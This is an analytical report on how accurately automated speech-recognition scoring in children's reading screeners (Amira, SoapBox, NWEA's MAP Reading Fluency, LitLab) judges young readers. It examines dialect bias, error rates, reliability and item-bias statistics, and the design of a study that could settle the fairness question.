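The researchers therefore suggest setting a separate threshold for each word. Their own examples are less convincing than "binoculars" and "heel", for which the published statistics imply about 200 answers each. They cite the printed words "after", whose kappa fell from 1.00 at 50 to .36 at 90, and "light", whose kappa rose from 0 to .78. The test statistics for these two words imply only 27 answers each. They also make it possible to work out what happened:

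- "After": humans failed one child. At 50, the system failed the same child and nobody else. At 90, it failed three more.
- "Light": humans failed two children. At 50, the system failed nobody. At 90, it failed both of them and one other child.

For each word, three of the 27 answers account for the entire change in kappa. Thresholds chosen from so few answers would mostly reflect chance, so a developer would need to test them on other children. That test should also compare groups, because a threshold that suits most children's pronunciation of "last" may be too strict for those who usually say "las'".

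Other research also suggests that some words are harder to score than others. In *Evaluating the scoring system of an AI-integrated app*, which the kindergarten study cites, Turner, Porter and colleagues tested software for young foreign-language learners. Its scores predicted human scores, but how well they did so depended on the word and on the learner's vocabulary and reading comprehension. In the Dutch SERDA data, van der Velde and colleagues found that one-syllable words and articles were generally less useful for telling strong readers from weak ones. Short, common words also had some of the lowest kappas in the kindergarten study, including "that" (.01), "has" (.05) and "does" (.12).

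### Other tests of single words and sounds

The kindergarten study tested one company's software against a single human score. *How well can automated speech processing score early elementary student verbal responses* addresses both limitations. This preprint compares a live examiner's marks with scores from SoapBox Labs, four other pronunciation scorers (Azure, Language Confidence, Speechace and SpeechSuper) and methods based on Whisper's transcripts. The children were in kindergarten and first grade, and each task had a sample of 100. The tasks were blending, word reading, naming pictures and deletion, in which a child says what is left of a word after removing one part.

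Two people also scored the audio recordings. Like the automated methods, they had only the sound to work from, but they were far more accurate. Poor recordings and the examiner's ability to see the child therefore cannot fully explain the difference between human and machine scores. The researchers concluded that automated scoring is not yet ready to replace human scorers.

These findings are hard to reconcile with how companies describe their products. SoapBox Labs offers its engine for dyslexia screening and for assessing phonemic awareness, the skill that blending tasks test. Developers can adjust the engine to a particular task, and the company may have improved it since these recordings were made. Schools should still ask for separate results on each task, because good results on picture naming would be almost no evidence that the engine scores blending accurately.

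Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues (2026), in *ASR In Literacy*, recommend scoring isolated words and sounds with models that check for a known target and are trained on data collected for the purpose, instead of general transcription models. The kindergarten results suggest that choosing a model that checks for a known target is not enough by itself, since SoapBox's software does this and still rejected most correct answers in blending.

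The scoring method also seems to matter. *Examining decoding items using engine transcriptions and scoring in early literacy assessment* (Schultz, Young and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring children who read single words aloud. Scoring the speech directly against a rubric gave better initial results than transcribing it and applying rules to the transcript, probably because rules can't recover a sound lost in transcription.

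Individual sounds are even harder to judge. *Human and automated assessments of children's pronunciation* describes a test of 26 children aged 5 to 7 with varied language backgrounds and speech needs. The automated system agreed with human evaluators on fewer than half of the sounds, while the humans agreed closely with one another. Agreement was similar in four subgroups, with no clear bias, but groups of six or seven children are too small to rule it out. As with blending, similar results across groups are not very reassuring when the results are poor in all of them.

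KIRA scores its word-reading task entirely from individual sounds. If its recogniser's 23% error rate on children's conversations also held for single words, and the errors were independent, KIRA would transcribe only about 46% of three-sound words without a mistake (0.77³). KIRA accepts only one pronunciation for 165 of its 170 words and two for the other five, such as "a" and "because". If a child uses a dialect form that KIRA doesn't accept, the report will show this normal pronunciation as a missing or substituted sound.

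Automated scoring has a better record on picture naming. *Automated Scoring of Tablet-Administered Expressive Language Tests* (Gale, Bird and colleagues, 2021) describes models that scored vocabulary and three sentence-level language tasks with high accuracy. In a vocabulary test, an assessor mainly needs to know which word the child chose. A wrong answer, such as "shoe" for "heel", usually sounds quite different from the right one, whereas a wrong answer in a reading test is often a word that differs by one sound.

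Automated scoring is also much more accurate when it only has to measure time, because recognition errors affect timing less than they affect judgements about words. In ROAR's naming tasks, the score is the time a child takes to name the letters or numbers, and automated times correlated above .90 with manual ones. It probably also helped that the children were over eight on average.

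## How scoring errors change which children are flagged

A word the software wrongly rejects changes a decision only if it helps push the child's total below a cut score. Norms convert the total into a percentile rank, its position among the scores of children in the same grade at the same time of year, and the publisher picks a percentile as the cut score. Amira Learning's screener, for example, combines words correct per minute (WCPM), naming speed and answers to shorter tasks into one score. Its dyslexia report gives a risk score from 1 to 99 and a label, "low risk" or "at risk".

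MAP Reading Fluency is a competing screener from NWEA, an American testing organisation. The *English MAP Reading Fluency Technical Report* (2024) recommends considering flagged children for further testing, more intensive teaching and more contact with their families.

### Checking flags against a later reading test

Developers check how often flags are right by screening a group of children and giving them a different reading test later. The delay matters because young children change quickly. Amira Learning's *Research On Amira Over Time* points out that a same-day comparison cannot show whether a screener predicts later reading.

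In its main study for kindergarten to third grade, the company compared its scores with MAP Growth, an end-of-year test that does not depend on speech scoring. It counted children below the 20th percentile on that test as struggling readers. It tried several cut scores on its screener and chose the 30th percentile, which flags more children than the 20th but misses fewer struggling readers. NWEA did a similar study of its screener but counted only children below the 10th percentile as struggling. The table applies each study's results for the fall of kindergarten to 1,000 children, assuming that exactly 20% of them later struggle in the company's case and 10% in NWEA's.

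| | Amira | MAP Reading Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77% | 74% |
| Specificity | 80% | 75% |
| Struggling readers flagged | 154 of 200 | 74 of 100 |
| Struggling readers missed | 46 | 26 |
| Other children flagged | 160 of 800 | 225 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 25% |

The two columns cannot be used to rank the products, because the studies define a struggling reader differently. NWEA's flags also come mostly from tasks that do not use speech scoring, so many wrong flags would occur even if the software recognized every child's speech perfectly.

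Amira's results were better in the other seasons and grades up to third grade, with sensitivity of 80% to 84% and specificity of 81% to 91%. The spring figures are weaker evidence of prediction, though, because the children took the later test soon afterwards. Sensitivity fell below 80% only in the fall of kindergarten, when a flag would give a school the most time to help.

Whether these figures are good enough depends on the standard. According to the National Center on Improving Literacy's *Understanding Literacy Screening*, the National Center on Intensive Intervention, which evaluates screening tests, requires 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity for its highest rating. Both companies' reports give the requirement as 80% for each. Both sensitivity requirements are below the 90% to 95% that Valencia and colleagues cite as the recommendation for a screening test.

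Amira Learning's sample included 8,218 kindergartners, but 74% of them came from one district, Baltimore County in Maryland. Among third graders, the share was 87%. Amira Learning and NWEA both break down their classification results by grade and season, but not by race, English-learner status or dialect. Sensitivity could therefore be much lower for a smaller group even when the overall figure is 77%.

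The later test also has to be independent of the software. For grades 4 to 6, Amira Learning used Hasbrouck and Tindal's WCPM norms as one of its standards. If its own software scored the readings that were compared with those norms, a child whose speech it misrecognized would score low on both measures, and the study would count a mistaken flag as correct.

### What a small group error does

Scores that are slightly too low for one group can noticeably increase the number of its children who are flagged. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the cut score is at the 20th percentile, which is 0.84 standard deviations below the average. If the software under-scores a group by *d* standard deviations, then

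Share of the group flagged = Φ(−0.84 + *d*)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a point. With no error, the share is 20%. If the software under-scores the group by 0.1 standard deviation, the share is about 23%, and at 0.2 it is about 26%. Among the second graders who read passages for NWEA in fall 2020, the standard deviation was 27 WCPM, so an error of 0.2 would be about 5 words per minute.

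NWEA's own comparison of human and machine scores found much smaller differences. On 188 recordings of Black students, the average machine score was 0.96 words per minute below the average human score (76.41 against 77.37). On 649 recordings of white students, it was 0.27 words per minute below. If the cutoff for flagging were the 20th percentile, an error of 0.96 words per minute would raise the flagged share of Black students only from 20% to about 21%.

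This is good evidence against a large average penalty by race, at least among children like those in the sample, who could already read a passage, at an average of 79 words per minute. The study analysed only 1,362 of the 1,728 recordings it sampled, after excluding those with problems such as distortion or background noise. It did not measure dialect, so it cannot rule out a larger penalty for children with high dialect density. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) describes a common fairness check of this kind, which compares human and machine averages by group in standard deviations, but notes that some groups are too small for it.

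### Random error moves children both ways

Random error moves some children's scores below the cut score and others above it, so the total number of flags can stay the same while many go to the wrong children.

Amira Learning reports a correlation of .84 between two tests that kindergartners took within two weeks of each other. If 84% of the variation in scores therefore reflects lasting differences between children, the other 16% is random. The table shows how many of 1,000 children this random variation would cause to be wrongly flagged or missed when the cut score flags a fifth of the population. A flagged child counts as wrongly flagged if their true score, free of all error, is above the lowest fifth, and an unflagged child counts as missed if their true score is in the lowest fifth.

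| Error | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Random only | 200 | 46 | 46 | 77% | 94% |
| Random, and scores 0.2 SD too low | 261 | 86 | 25 | 88% | 89% |
| Random, and scores 0.2 SD too high | 149 | 21 | 72 | 64% | 97% |

Under-scoring nearly doubles the wrong flags, but it also means the screener misses fewer struggling readers. A study that compared only sensitivity across groups would therefore make the screener look best for the group it under-scores. Over-scoring reduces wrong flags but misses more struggling readers, so fewer children in the group get the help they need.

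A fall in the number of flags is hard to interpret. Amira Learning says that its screener flagged 26% fewer English learners in New Mexico than the previous test did, and takes this as a sign of less bias. The drop could come from fewer wrong flags or from more missed children, and only a later reading test can show which.

### Children near the cut and the weakest readers

The same scoring error matters far more for children just above the cut score than for those well above it. With the random error assumed above, a child who would average 0.2 standard deviations above the cut score over many tests has a 31% chance of being flagged on any one test. If the software also scores the child 0.2 standard deviations too low, the chance rises to 50%. For a child one standard deviation above the cut score, the same reduction raises the chance only from about 0.6% to 2%.

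In the youngest grades, many children score close to the cutoff for being flagged. Amira Learning reports scores as grade levels, so 0.1 is about a month of progress. In its study, the 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles in the fall of kindergarten were −0.30, −0.20 and −0.10, so an error of 0.1 could move a child by ten percentile points. In the fall of third grade, the 20th and 30th percentiles were 1.99 and 2.50, and the same error would move a child by about two percentile points.

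The weakest readers are usually so far below the cut score that small scoring errors don't change whether they are flagged, but the errors in their scores may be large. Suppose software rejects 5% of correct words and accepts 30% of misread ones. A child who reads 36 of 40 words correctly gets credit for about 35. A child who reads only 10 correctly gets credit for between 18 and 19, because the software accepts about 9 of the 30 misread words. If the cut score were 15, the software would miss this second child, whose difficulty any teacher would notice. The machine in Downey and colleagues' study made the same kind of error when it gave one child a 21 instead of a 3.

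Scores can also be too low, because free transcription may reject many of a struggling reader's correct words. Whether a system scores weak readers too high or too low therefore depends on its design.

In the Dutch SERDA study, Van der Velde found that the app's estimates of accuracy were least certain for the weakest and strongest readers. He also used the app's scores to sort children into low, average and high groups, and compared these with groups based on two teacher-scored tests. Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was .65 for word reading and .73 for passages. This is moderate to good agreement, but kappa does not measure how many of the weakest readers the app placed in the average group.

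### Why equating can leave a group's error in place

A developer can correct for software that scores everyone too low. The simplest way is to have humans and software score the same readings and add the average difference to every machine score. A more flexible method, equipercentile equating, replaces each machine score with the human score at the same percentile, so the correction can be larger for slow readers than for fast ones.

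The CORE recogniser under-scored second graders by an average of 4.7 words per minute on 85-word passages, and either method could remove an average error like this. Norms can have the same effect without equating. Amira Learning's national norms come from children who took its own test, so if the software scored every child five words too low, their percentile ranks would stay the same.

Adding the average error to every score does not remove the extra error in one group's scores. Suppose the software scores 90% of pupils 4 words per minute too low and the other 10%, who speak a dialect, 14 too low. The average error is 5, so the developer adds 5 to every score. The dialect speakers' scores are then still 9 too low, and the other pupils' scores are 1 too high.

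| | Most pupils | Dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Error before equating | −4 | −14 |
| Error after equating | +1 | −9 |

The average score is now exactly right, but dialect speakers still score 10 words per minute below classmates who read equally well. Equipercentile equating has the same limit, because it gives the same converted score to any two children with the same machine score. A separate conversion for each group would not solve the problem either, because schools rarely record dialect, and a conversion based on race would also raise the scores of Black children whose speech the software already recognizes accurately.

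### The harm of a wrong flag and of a missed child

Following up wrong flags takes time. MAP Reading Fluency flags roughly 300 of every 1,000 children in the fall of kindergarten. Giving each of them a 15-minute follow-up test would take 75 hours, about 56 of them spent on children who were not struggling readers by NWEA's definition. A wrongly flagged child may also miss other lessons for extra teaching, the family may worry, and a teacher may come to expect less of the child. If the child was flagged because of pronunciation, the extra teaching may consist of practising words the child can already read.

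A follow-up test can correct a wrong flag within weeks, but a missed child may not be tested again until the next screening. ROAR's *Validity* explains that the difficulties of children with dyslexia tend to last throughout their schooling unless they get additional support. This is a good reason to accept several wrong flags for each missed child, if the follow-up is quick and the school does not treat the flag as final.

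The two companies' studies count these mistakes but do not follow the children afterwards, so they cannot show how much harm either kind does. That would require comparing the later progress of wrongly flagged and missed children with that of similar children whom the screener classified correctly. The harm also depends on how the school responds, since a flag could lead to ten minutes with a teacher or a term in a separate reading group.

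### Repeated tests and second measures

The National Center on Improving Literacy (2026) recommends screening all students several times a year instead of selecting children with a single test. In the random-error example above, averaging two tests would reduce the number of missed children from 46 to 33 in 1,000, and averaging four would reduce it to 24. The number of children wrongly flagged would fall by the same amount. Using passages of equal difficulty also reduces random error. When NWEA adjusted its scores for the difficulty of each passage, the typical variation in one child's fall 2018 scores dropped from 12.2 to 7.6 words per minute.

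Even after four tests, a group that the software scores 0.2 standard deviations too low would have more than 60 extra flags per 1,000 children.

Repeated tests also show whether extra teaching is working, but they seem least accurate for the children who most need that teaching. Amira Learning reports that its growth projections were correct for 85% of children with typical growth and 89% of those with high growth, but only 63% of those with low growth. Its growth estimates were least reliable in kindergarten, with a reliability of .57.

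A second measure can catch a systematic error if the cause of that error does not affect it too. Another spoken task scored by the same software will probably penalise the same children, but a task answered on a touchscreen will not. If a child scored low on reading aloud but well on matching letters to sounds on a touchscreen, that would be a reason to listen to the recording.

The school also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose two tests each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and their errors are independent. Flagging children who fail either test would catch 96% of struggling readers but wrongly flag 36% of the others. Flagging only those who fail both would wrongly flag 4% of the others but catch only 64% of struggling readers.

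### Human review of uncertain cases

Human review is practical if the software keeps the sound. NWEA (2026) advertises recordings that teachers can play back.

One approach is to have a person listen to the recording of every child who scores near the cut. With a cut at the 20th percentile, about 17% of children score within 0.3 standard deviations of it. In a district with 1,000 children in a grade, that is about 170 one-minute recordings, or about three hours of listening before any replays. This is little time given the children it protects. The review corrects words that the software recognized incorrectly, but it cannot correct for a child being tired that day. It also would not have found the child who scored 21 but should have scored 3.

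Another approach is to have people review the recordings the software is least confident about. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) cites research on short written answers in which sending uncertain cases to human raters could eliminate serious scoring errors on roughly half of the test data.

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found that speech recognition confidence scores were related to whether a word was correct, but the scores for correct and incorrect words overlapped too much for a useful threshold. Highlighting low-confidence words did not help people correct transcripts faster. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) tries to identify whole utterances that need no human check, partly because existing confidence measures may work poorly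 on children's speech.

Reviewing only low-confidence cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that gave no answer when their confidence score was low. On a language task, keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the group with the second-lowest accuracy, but only from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest. On a set of photographs, accuracy for the lowest group fell because the models often gave wrong answers about it with high confidence.

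These experiments used images and text, not speech, but the same could happen with a reading test. Software that has learned to treat "col'" as a misreading of "cold" may reject it with high confidence, so no reviewer would hear the recording. If the software's confidence is instead low for most dialect speakers, review creates the problem that *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls a "two-track decision process". Some children get an immediate result, while others wait for a person whose judgement may be better or worse than the software's.

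Checking a random sample of responses can find errors that the scoring system made with high confidence. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (2021) describes the two usual extremes in language testing: humans score every response, as in the TOEFL, or machines do all the scoring, as in the Duolingo English Test. It proposes sending a sample of machine-scored responses to expert raters. A district could do this with recordings from every score and confidence level, including enough dialect speakers and beginners to estimate the error for each group. The sample would reveal errors that affect a group, but it would not correct the scores of children outside the sample, and it would work only if the raters know the dialect.

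## What reliability, item-bias and agreement statistics show about fairness

Few districts have the raters for such a check, so most rely on statistics that the developer publishes. Amira Learning published one of the fullest sets in its May 2026 white paper, *Delivering Equity*. The company is evaluating its own product, but it reports results for many groups of children, and it says most developers of competing screeners have not given states comparable figures.

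### The company's case

Half of the recordings used to train Amira Learning's speech model come from schools where more than 75% of students are children of colour. Experts labelled the reading errors in a smaller set of recordings, in which 25% of the students are African American, 28% are English learners in the United States and 14% live in other countries. These experts must not mark accent or dialect as an error. The rule covers any stable speech pattern, such as /w/ for /r/ in a young child or /h/ for /j/ in a child whose first language is Spanish. Amira Learning calls this rule its most important safeguard, because the software is trained to score as the annotators do. However, the company says its software does not "completely discount accent and dialect" when it cannot distinguish them from a reading error, so the rule does not settle how to score "col'" for "cold".

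The main results are these:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal consistency, kindergarten to grade 2 | .90 to .96 in every group |
| Correlation between human and machine scores, same grades | .91 to .98 in every group |
| Items unusually hard or easy for one group | 0.8% to 5% of items |
| Agreement on words, Texas district | 97.2% for native English speakers, 95.8% for others |
| Agreement on words, recordings kept out of training | 95.6% for African American students, 95.1% for English learners, 95.0% for other U.S. students, 94.2% for students abroad |

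Amira Learning argues that if its software misheard Black children or English learners, their scores would be less reliable, more items would be unusually hard for them, and human scorers would disagree with the software more often. The company finds almost none of this and concludes that the hypothesis of bias is "disproven by 7 separate definitive analyses". Testing predictions in this way is sound, but a statistic is evidence against bias only if bias would have changed it.

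### Internal consistency

Internal consistency is the degree to which a test's items rank children in the same way. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, so alpha depends on the spread of a group's scores and not on the average itself. If software subtracts five points from the score of every child in a group, the spread and alpha stay the same.

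Random errors lower alpha because they make the items agree less. An alpha of .90 for Black kindergartners is therefore useful evidence that the software does not score their speech erratically, but it does not show whether the software lowers their scores by a constant amount.

A penalty that varies from child to child can raise alpha. Suppose the items of a 20-item test correlate with one another at .25 on average, which gives an alpha of .87. Now suppose the software takes more points off children who use more dialect features, with each child losing a similar amount on every item, and this adds 5% to the variance of each item. The items now have dialect in common as well as reading skill. Their average correlation rises to .29 and alpha to .89, although the test has become a worse measure of reading.

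Amira Learning points out that first-grade English learners' scores have the highest internal consistency in its comparison, with an alpha of .96 compared with .93 for their classmates. The most likely reason is that these children differ more from one another in skill. A stable effect of accent on their scores would also raise alpha, which does not distinguish between the two explanations.

According to Amira Learning's technical guide, the company had too few students with speech or hearing impairments to report the reliability of their scores separately. Because the test scores speech, these figures would be among the most important.

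The white paper has another column headed "Agreement with Humans". According to the technical guide, these figures are correlations between composite scores from the software and from human raters, not the share of answers on which the two agree. A constant penalty changes neither a correlation nor alpha. The composite may also include the blending task, which children answer by choosing a picture rather than speaking, and including it would raise the correlation. The guide gives a correlation of .98 for 6,771 first graders overall, but .94 for boys and .94 for girls, who together number 7,856. At least some of these figures must come from different samples.

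### Differential item functioning

Test developers look for biased items by analysing differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder for one group than for another among people with the same overall score or estimated ability. Amira Learning's technical guide describes a common model for this purpose:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a right answer, θ is the child's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker readers. The developer estimates a and b for each group. If either value differs between groups, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF).

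The weakness is that the developer estimates θ from the same scores. Suppose the software handles a dialect poorly and lowers a speaker's chance on every item as much as a 0.3 drop in ability would. The table shows the chance of a right answer on three items, with *a* set to 1.

| Child | True ability | Estimated ability | Easy item (b = −1) | Medium item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
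| Dialect speaker | 0 | −0.3 | 67% | 43% | 21% |
| Classmate who reads equally well | 0 | 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Classmate who reads less well | −0.3 | −0.3 | 67% | 43% | 21% |

A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares children with the same estimated ability. If the software marks down a dialect speaker, the analysis matches that child with a classmate who reads less well. When the two have the same chance of being marked correct on every item, the analysis finds no bias. Comparing the dialect speaker with a classmate who reads equally well would reveal the penalty, but this requires a measure of ability that does not come from the software.

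If the software penalises only some items, the item-bias analysis underestimates the penalty on those items and makes the others look too easy for dialect speakers. Suppose that on a 20-item test the software lowers dialect speakers' scores by 10 percentage points on each of the ten words that end in two consonants and doesn't affect the other ten. Dialect speakers then lose one point in total on average, so a dialect speaker with the same total as a classmate who doesn't speak the dialect is really one point better, or about 5 percentage points better per item. Because the analysis compares children with the same total, it will show the ten penalised items as 5 percentage points too hard for dialect speakers and the other ten as 5 percentage points too easy.

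Matching children on a total that contains the penalty tends to produce some flagged items that favour one group and some that favour the other, whether or not the software is biased. This weakens Amira Learning's argument that such a split among its own flagged items is a sign of random variation. In second grade, for example, three of the five flagged items in the Black–white comparison favoured white students and two favoured Black students.

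The published DIF results are also old, dating from 2020, and come from at most 743 children per task. They compare boys with girls, Black with white children, and Hispanic with white children, but not English learners with other children, and they do not cover passage reading. If 150 of the kindergartners were Black and 400 were white, an item that about 70% of children answer correctly would have to be roughly 12 percentage points harder for one group for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

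The company's ceiling of 5% also depends on what counts as an item. In each grade, 36 of the items belong to rapid naming, in which a child names familiar things as fast as possible. None of these items showed DIF between Black and white children in kindergarten or second grade. Without them, the share of items with DIF rises from 4.8% to 6.8% in kindergarten (6 of 88) and from 5% to 7.8% in second grade (5 of 64). With so few items, chance could easily explain either figure. The company has since removed the flagged items.

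DIF analysis is still a good way to find a single word that the software scores badly for one group. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, by researchers at the testing organisation ETS, recommends checking the human scores for DIF first and then the machine scores. If the word "cold" shows DIF only in the machine scores, the software is the likely cause.

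### Agreement with human scorers

Agreement figures are more direct evidence because they compare the software with something outside it. In spring 2026, human scorers in seven schools in a Texas district marked 1,827 passage readings, about 302,000 words, by children from kindergarten to fifth grade. They agreed with the software on 96.9% of words. The average kappa was .71 for native English speakers and .68 for other children.

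The rate of disagreement was 2.8% for native speakers and 4.2% for the other group, which is 50% higher. Amira Learning describes this difference of 1.4 percentage points as within the noise of any such study, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Words from one reading tend to be scored alike, which makes the estimates less precise than they would be if the words were independent. Even if the correlation within a reading is 0.1, the difference is about four times its standard error.

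The software's handling of accents is only one possible cause. The second group may have included more beginners, or the human raters may have been less sure what these children said. The ETS researchers recommend measuring agreement between human raters separately for each group, which would test the last possibility. The white paper does not report this agreement by group.

Percent agreement also does not separate false rejections from false acceptances. The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 words, both with the 95.8% agreement that the Texas study found for non-native speakers.

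| | Software too strict | Software too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Words that humans marked wrong | 56 | 82 |
| Words that the software marked wrong | 82 | 56 |
| Correct words rejected | 34 of 944 (3.6%) | 8 of 918 (0.9%) |
| Misread words accepted | 8 of 56 (14%) | 34 of 82 (41%) |
| Agreement | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Kappa | .67 | .67 |

Kappa is the same in both columns because it does not depend on which scorer is stricter, but the difference matters a great deal for the children. In the first case, the software lowers the count of correct words by 2.6 per 100, and some good readers are sent for extra help as a result. In the second, it raises the count by 2.6 per 100 and misses two-fifths of the misreadings.

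We can't tell from general principles which case applies to English learners. An unfamiliar accent makes the software more likely to reject words that were read correctly, but software that is given the printed text is also more likely to accept a misreading.

The company's best evidence on Black children comes from recordings it kept out of training, where agreement between the software and human annotators was 95.6% for Black children and 95.1% overall. If the software had a large problem with Black children's speech, their figure would probably have been lower. But the group is defined by race and may include few children with high dialect density. Agreement also depends on how many words each group misreads. And because the software is compared with the annotators' labels, it is scored as correct when it repeats an annotator's mistake of marking a dialect form as a reading error.

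The white paper also mentions field tests in which teachers re-scored the software's work and corrected it about equally often for every group, but it gives no numbers. Teachers who start from the software's marks may leave doubtful ones unchanged, which is a reason to have people score recordings without seeing those marks.

The company says that when the software and a human scorer disagree, the cause is nearly always poor sound, a mistake in the class roster or a failure to follow the testing rules. Poor sound is certainly a common cause, but a child whose score is too low because of classroom noise has still been scored wrongly. If one group of children attends noisier schools, leaving out bad recordings would remove a real difference between groups from the analysis.

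The software uses the child's grade level from the roster as an input to scoring, so the same recording may get a different score if the child is listed in first grade rather than third. Amira Learning could measure this effect by scoring a set of recordings twice, changing only the grade.

### Limits for differences between groups

The simplest check for a constant penalty is to compare average scores. For each group, the developer calculates

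Standardized mean difference = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed limits that many testing programmes have adopted. The correlation between machine and human scores should be at least .70 and no more than .10 below the correlation between two human raters. The standardized mean difference between machine and human scores should be no larger than 0.15 for all test-takers together and 0.10 for any group.

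For the second graders NWEA tested, the limit of 0.10 equals 2.7 words correct per minute (WCPM), enough to raise the share of a group flagged from 20% to about 23%. The difference NWEA found for Black students is well within that limit. Amira Learning publishes correlations of .990 to .997 between human and machine WCPM by group. It does not publish the average differences, which anyone with both sets of scores could calculate within minutes.

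These limits are rules of thumb, and a system can meet them for the wrong reasons. The ETS researchers had GPT-4 score essays that human raters had already scored. On 123 answers from the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of .79 with the second human rater's scores, compared with .70 between the two human raters. The researchers still wanted experts to review the essays, because the correlation could not show that GPT-4's scores were based on good reasons.

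### Fewer flags for English learners

The company also cites results from New Mexico, where schools replaced a keyboard-based screener with Amira's in 2025 and the share of English learners flagged as struggling fell from 54% to 40%. The company reasons that software that misheard these children would have flagged more of them.

The share of other children flagged fell as well, from 29% to 24%, so part of the drop came from the test flagging fewer children in both groups. But if scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the groups also narrowed, from about 0.65 standard deviations to 0.45.

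But the two tests differ in more than speech scoring. The new one can give English learners their instructions in Spanish, for example. Suppose this raises their scores by 0.3 standard deviations while the speech scoring lowers them by 0.1. The gap would narrow by the observed 0.2 even though the software under-scored English learners.

Amira Learning acknowledges that the comparison does not prove that its speech scoring is free of bias. It says a full evaluation requires checking each task for fairness and analyzing errors by accent, and that this work is under way.

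### Learning gains are a different question

Companies also point to studies in which children who used their software learned more. Education Week (2025) reports that most research on Amira compares students who used it more with those who used it less, and that a comparison in Louisiana found small gains over students without access. Amira Learning's *Using Amira to Increase Performance on DIBELS Reading Outcomes* used a matched comparison of more than 15,000 students and found gains from the company's tutoring program of 0.26 standard deviations in kindergarten and 0.06 in first grade.

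A recent study of another product, LitLab, measured both learning and scoring. LitLab records children from kindergarten to second grade as they read stories, scores their accuracy and speed, and shows teachers the results. The nonprofit Accelerate funded the independent evaluation in nine Arkansas schools and summarised it in *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026). The researchers matched 208 children who used LitLab for about 14 weeks with 202 similar children who did not. The LitLab group scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the state reading test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.60. More than half of the children were Black.

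The size of this gain is uncertain. The teachers had volunteered, so they may have been better or more motivated than average, and the only measure of the children's starting point was a rating of "ready" or "at risk". The researchers also wrote that the result needs scrutiny before it can be trusted.

Even if the gain is real, it does not show that the scores were accurate. The median child spent 255 minutes on LitLab, and that much practice could help even if the program gave every reading the same score. If accurate scores had produced the gain by guiding teachers, students whose teachers spent more time with the results should have done better, but they did not consistently do so.

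In the evaluation's separate check of 200 recordings, LitLab's score typically differed from the mean of two human raters' scores by 6.7%, while the two raters differed from each other by 3.1%. This comparison makes the software look slightly better than it is, because averaging two raters' scores reduces random error. If the raters' errors are independent, a third human rater would typically differ from that average by only about 2.7%, so LitLab's difference was about two and a half times as large as a human rater's would be.

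The researchers calculated reading speed from LitLab's practice data, and it correlated at .52 with the state test. Accelerate advises schools to use a proper screener to find struggling readers, since a low LitLab score may come from a soft voice or a noisy room. The majority-Black sample learned more with the tool, but the summary does not give scoring accuracy by race or dialect, so the tool's accuracy for Black children is still unknown.

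### A study that could answer the question

A study of fairness would start with recordings from ordinary classrooms, including beginners and quiet readers. The researchers would keep every session, even those the software could not score, and count how many sessions in each group went unscored. They would also report results for each task separately. In *ASR In Literacy*, Henkel and colleagues call for tests that distinguish isolated letter sounds, blending and connected speech.

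Two people who know the children's dialects would then mark each word without seeing the software's marks, each other's marks or the child's race. A third would settle disagreements and check a sample of the words the first two agreed on. Expert labellers often disagree about children's sounds, so the study should publish the agreement between raters for each group. That agreement limits how closely any software could be expected to match the raters.

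The researchers would measure dialect density from a separate speech sample, such as a short sentence-repetition task. If they measured it from the test itself, a child who misread "cold" as "coal" would appear to use more dialect features, and the software's correct rejections of such errors would look like a penalty for dialect.

The main comparison is between children who read equally well. Weak readers hesitate and restart more, which causes false rejections in any dialect, so a group with more weak readers will have more of them even if the software handles its pronunciation perfectly. A regression can separate these influences:

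Log odds of a false rejection = b₀ + b₁ × dialect density + b₂ × reading skill + b₃ × age + b₄ × (dialect density × age)

With age centred on the sample mean, b₁ is the dialect penalty for children of average age and equal skill. A negative b₄ means the penalty is larger for younger children, but there is almost no evidence on whether it is. The model must also allow for differences between individual children and between words. The measure of reading skill must come from outside the software, for the same reason that a DIF analysis needs an outside measure. A second regression, on misread words only, would estimate the same effects for false acceptances.

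The last part is an outside criterion, a reading test given some months later that children answer without speaking. Suppose the software gives dialect speakers and their classmates the same score of 50 WCPM, but the dialect speakers later score 5 points higher on the written test. The software may have under-scored them, or they may have had better teaching. Human scores of the same recordings help distinguish these explanations. If dialect speakers score only 1 point higher on the written test than classmates with the same human score, the software's scoring probably accounts for the other 4 points.

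### How many children it would need

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 5% of correctly read words in one group and 7% in another, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every word were independent, the number of correctly read words they would need from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

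With p₁ = 0.07 and p₂ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,200 words, or 44 children who each read 50 words correctly.

The words are not independent, however, because a child with an unusual voice will have many words rejected. If m is the number of words per child and ρ is the correlation between words from the same child, the researchers have to multiply n by

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

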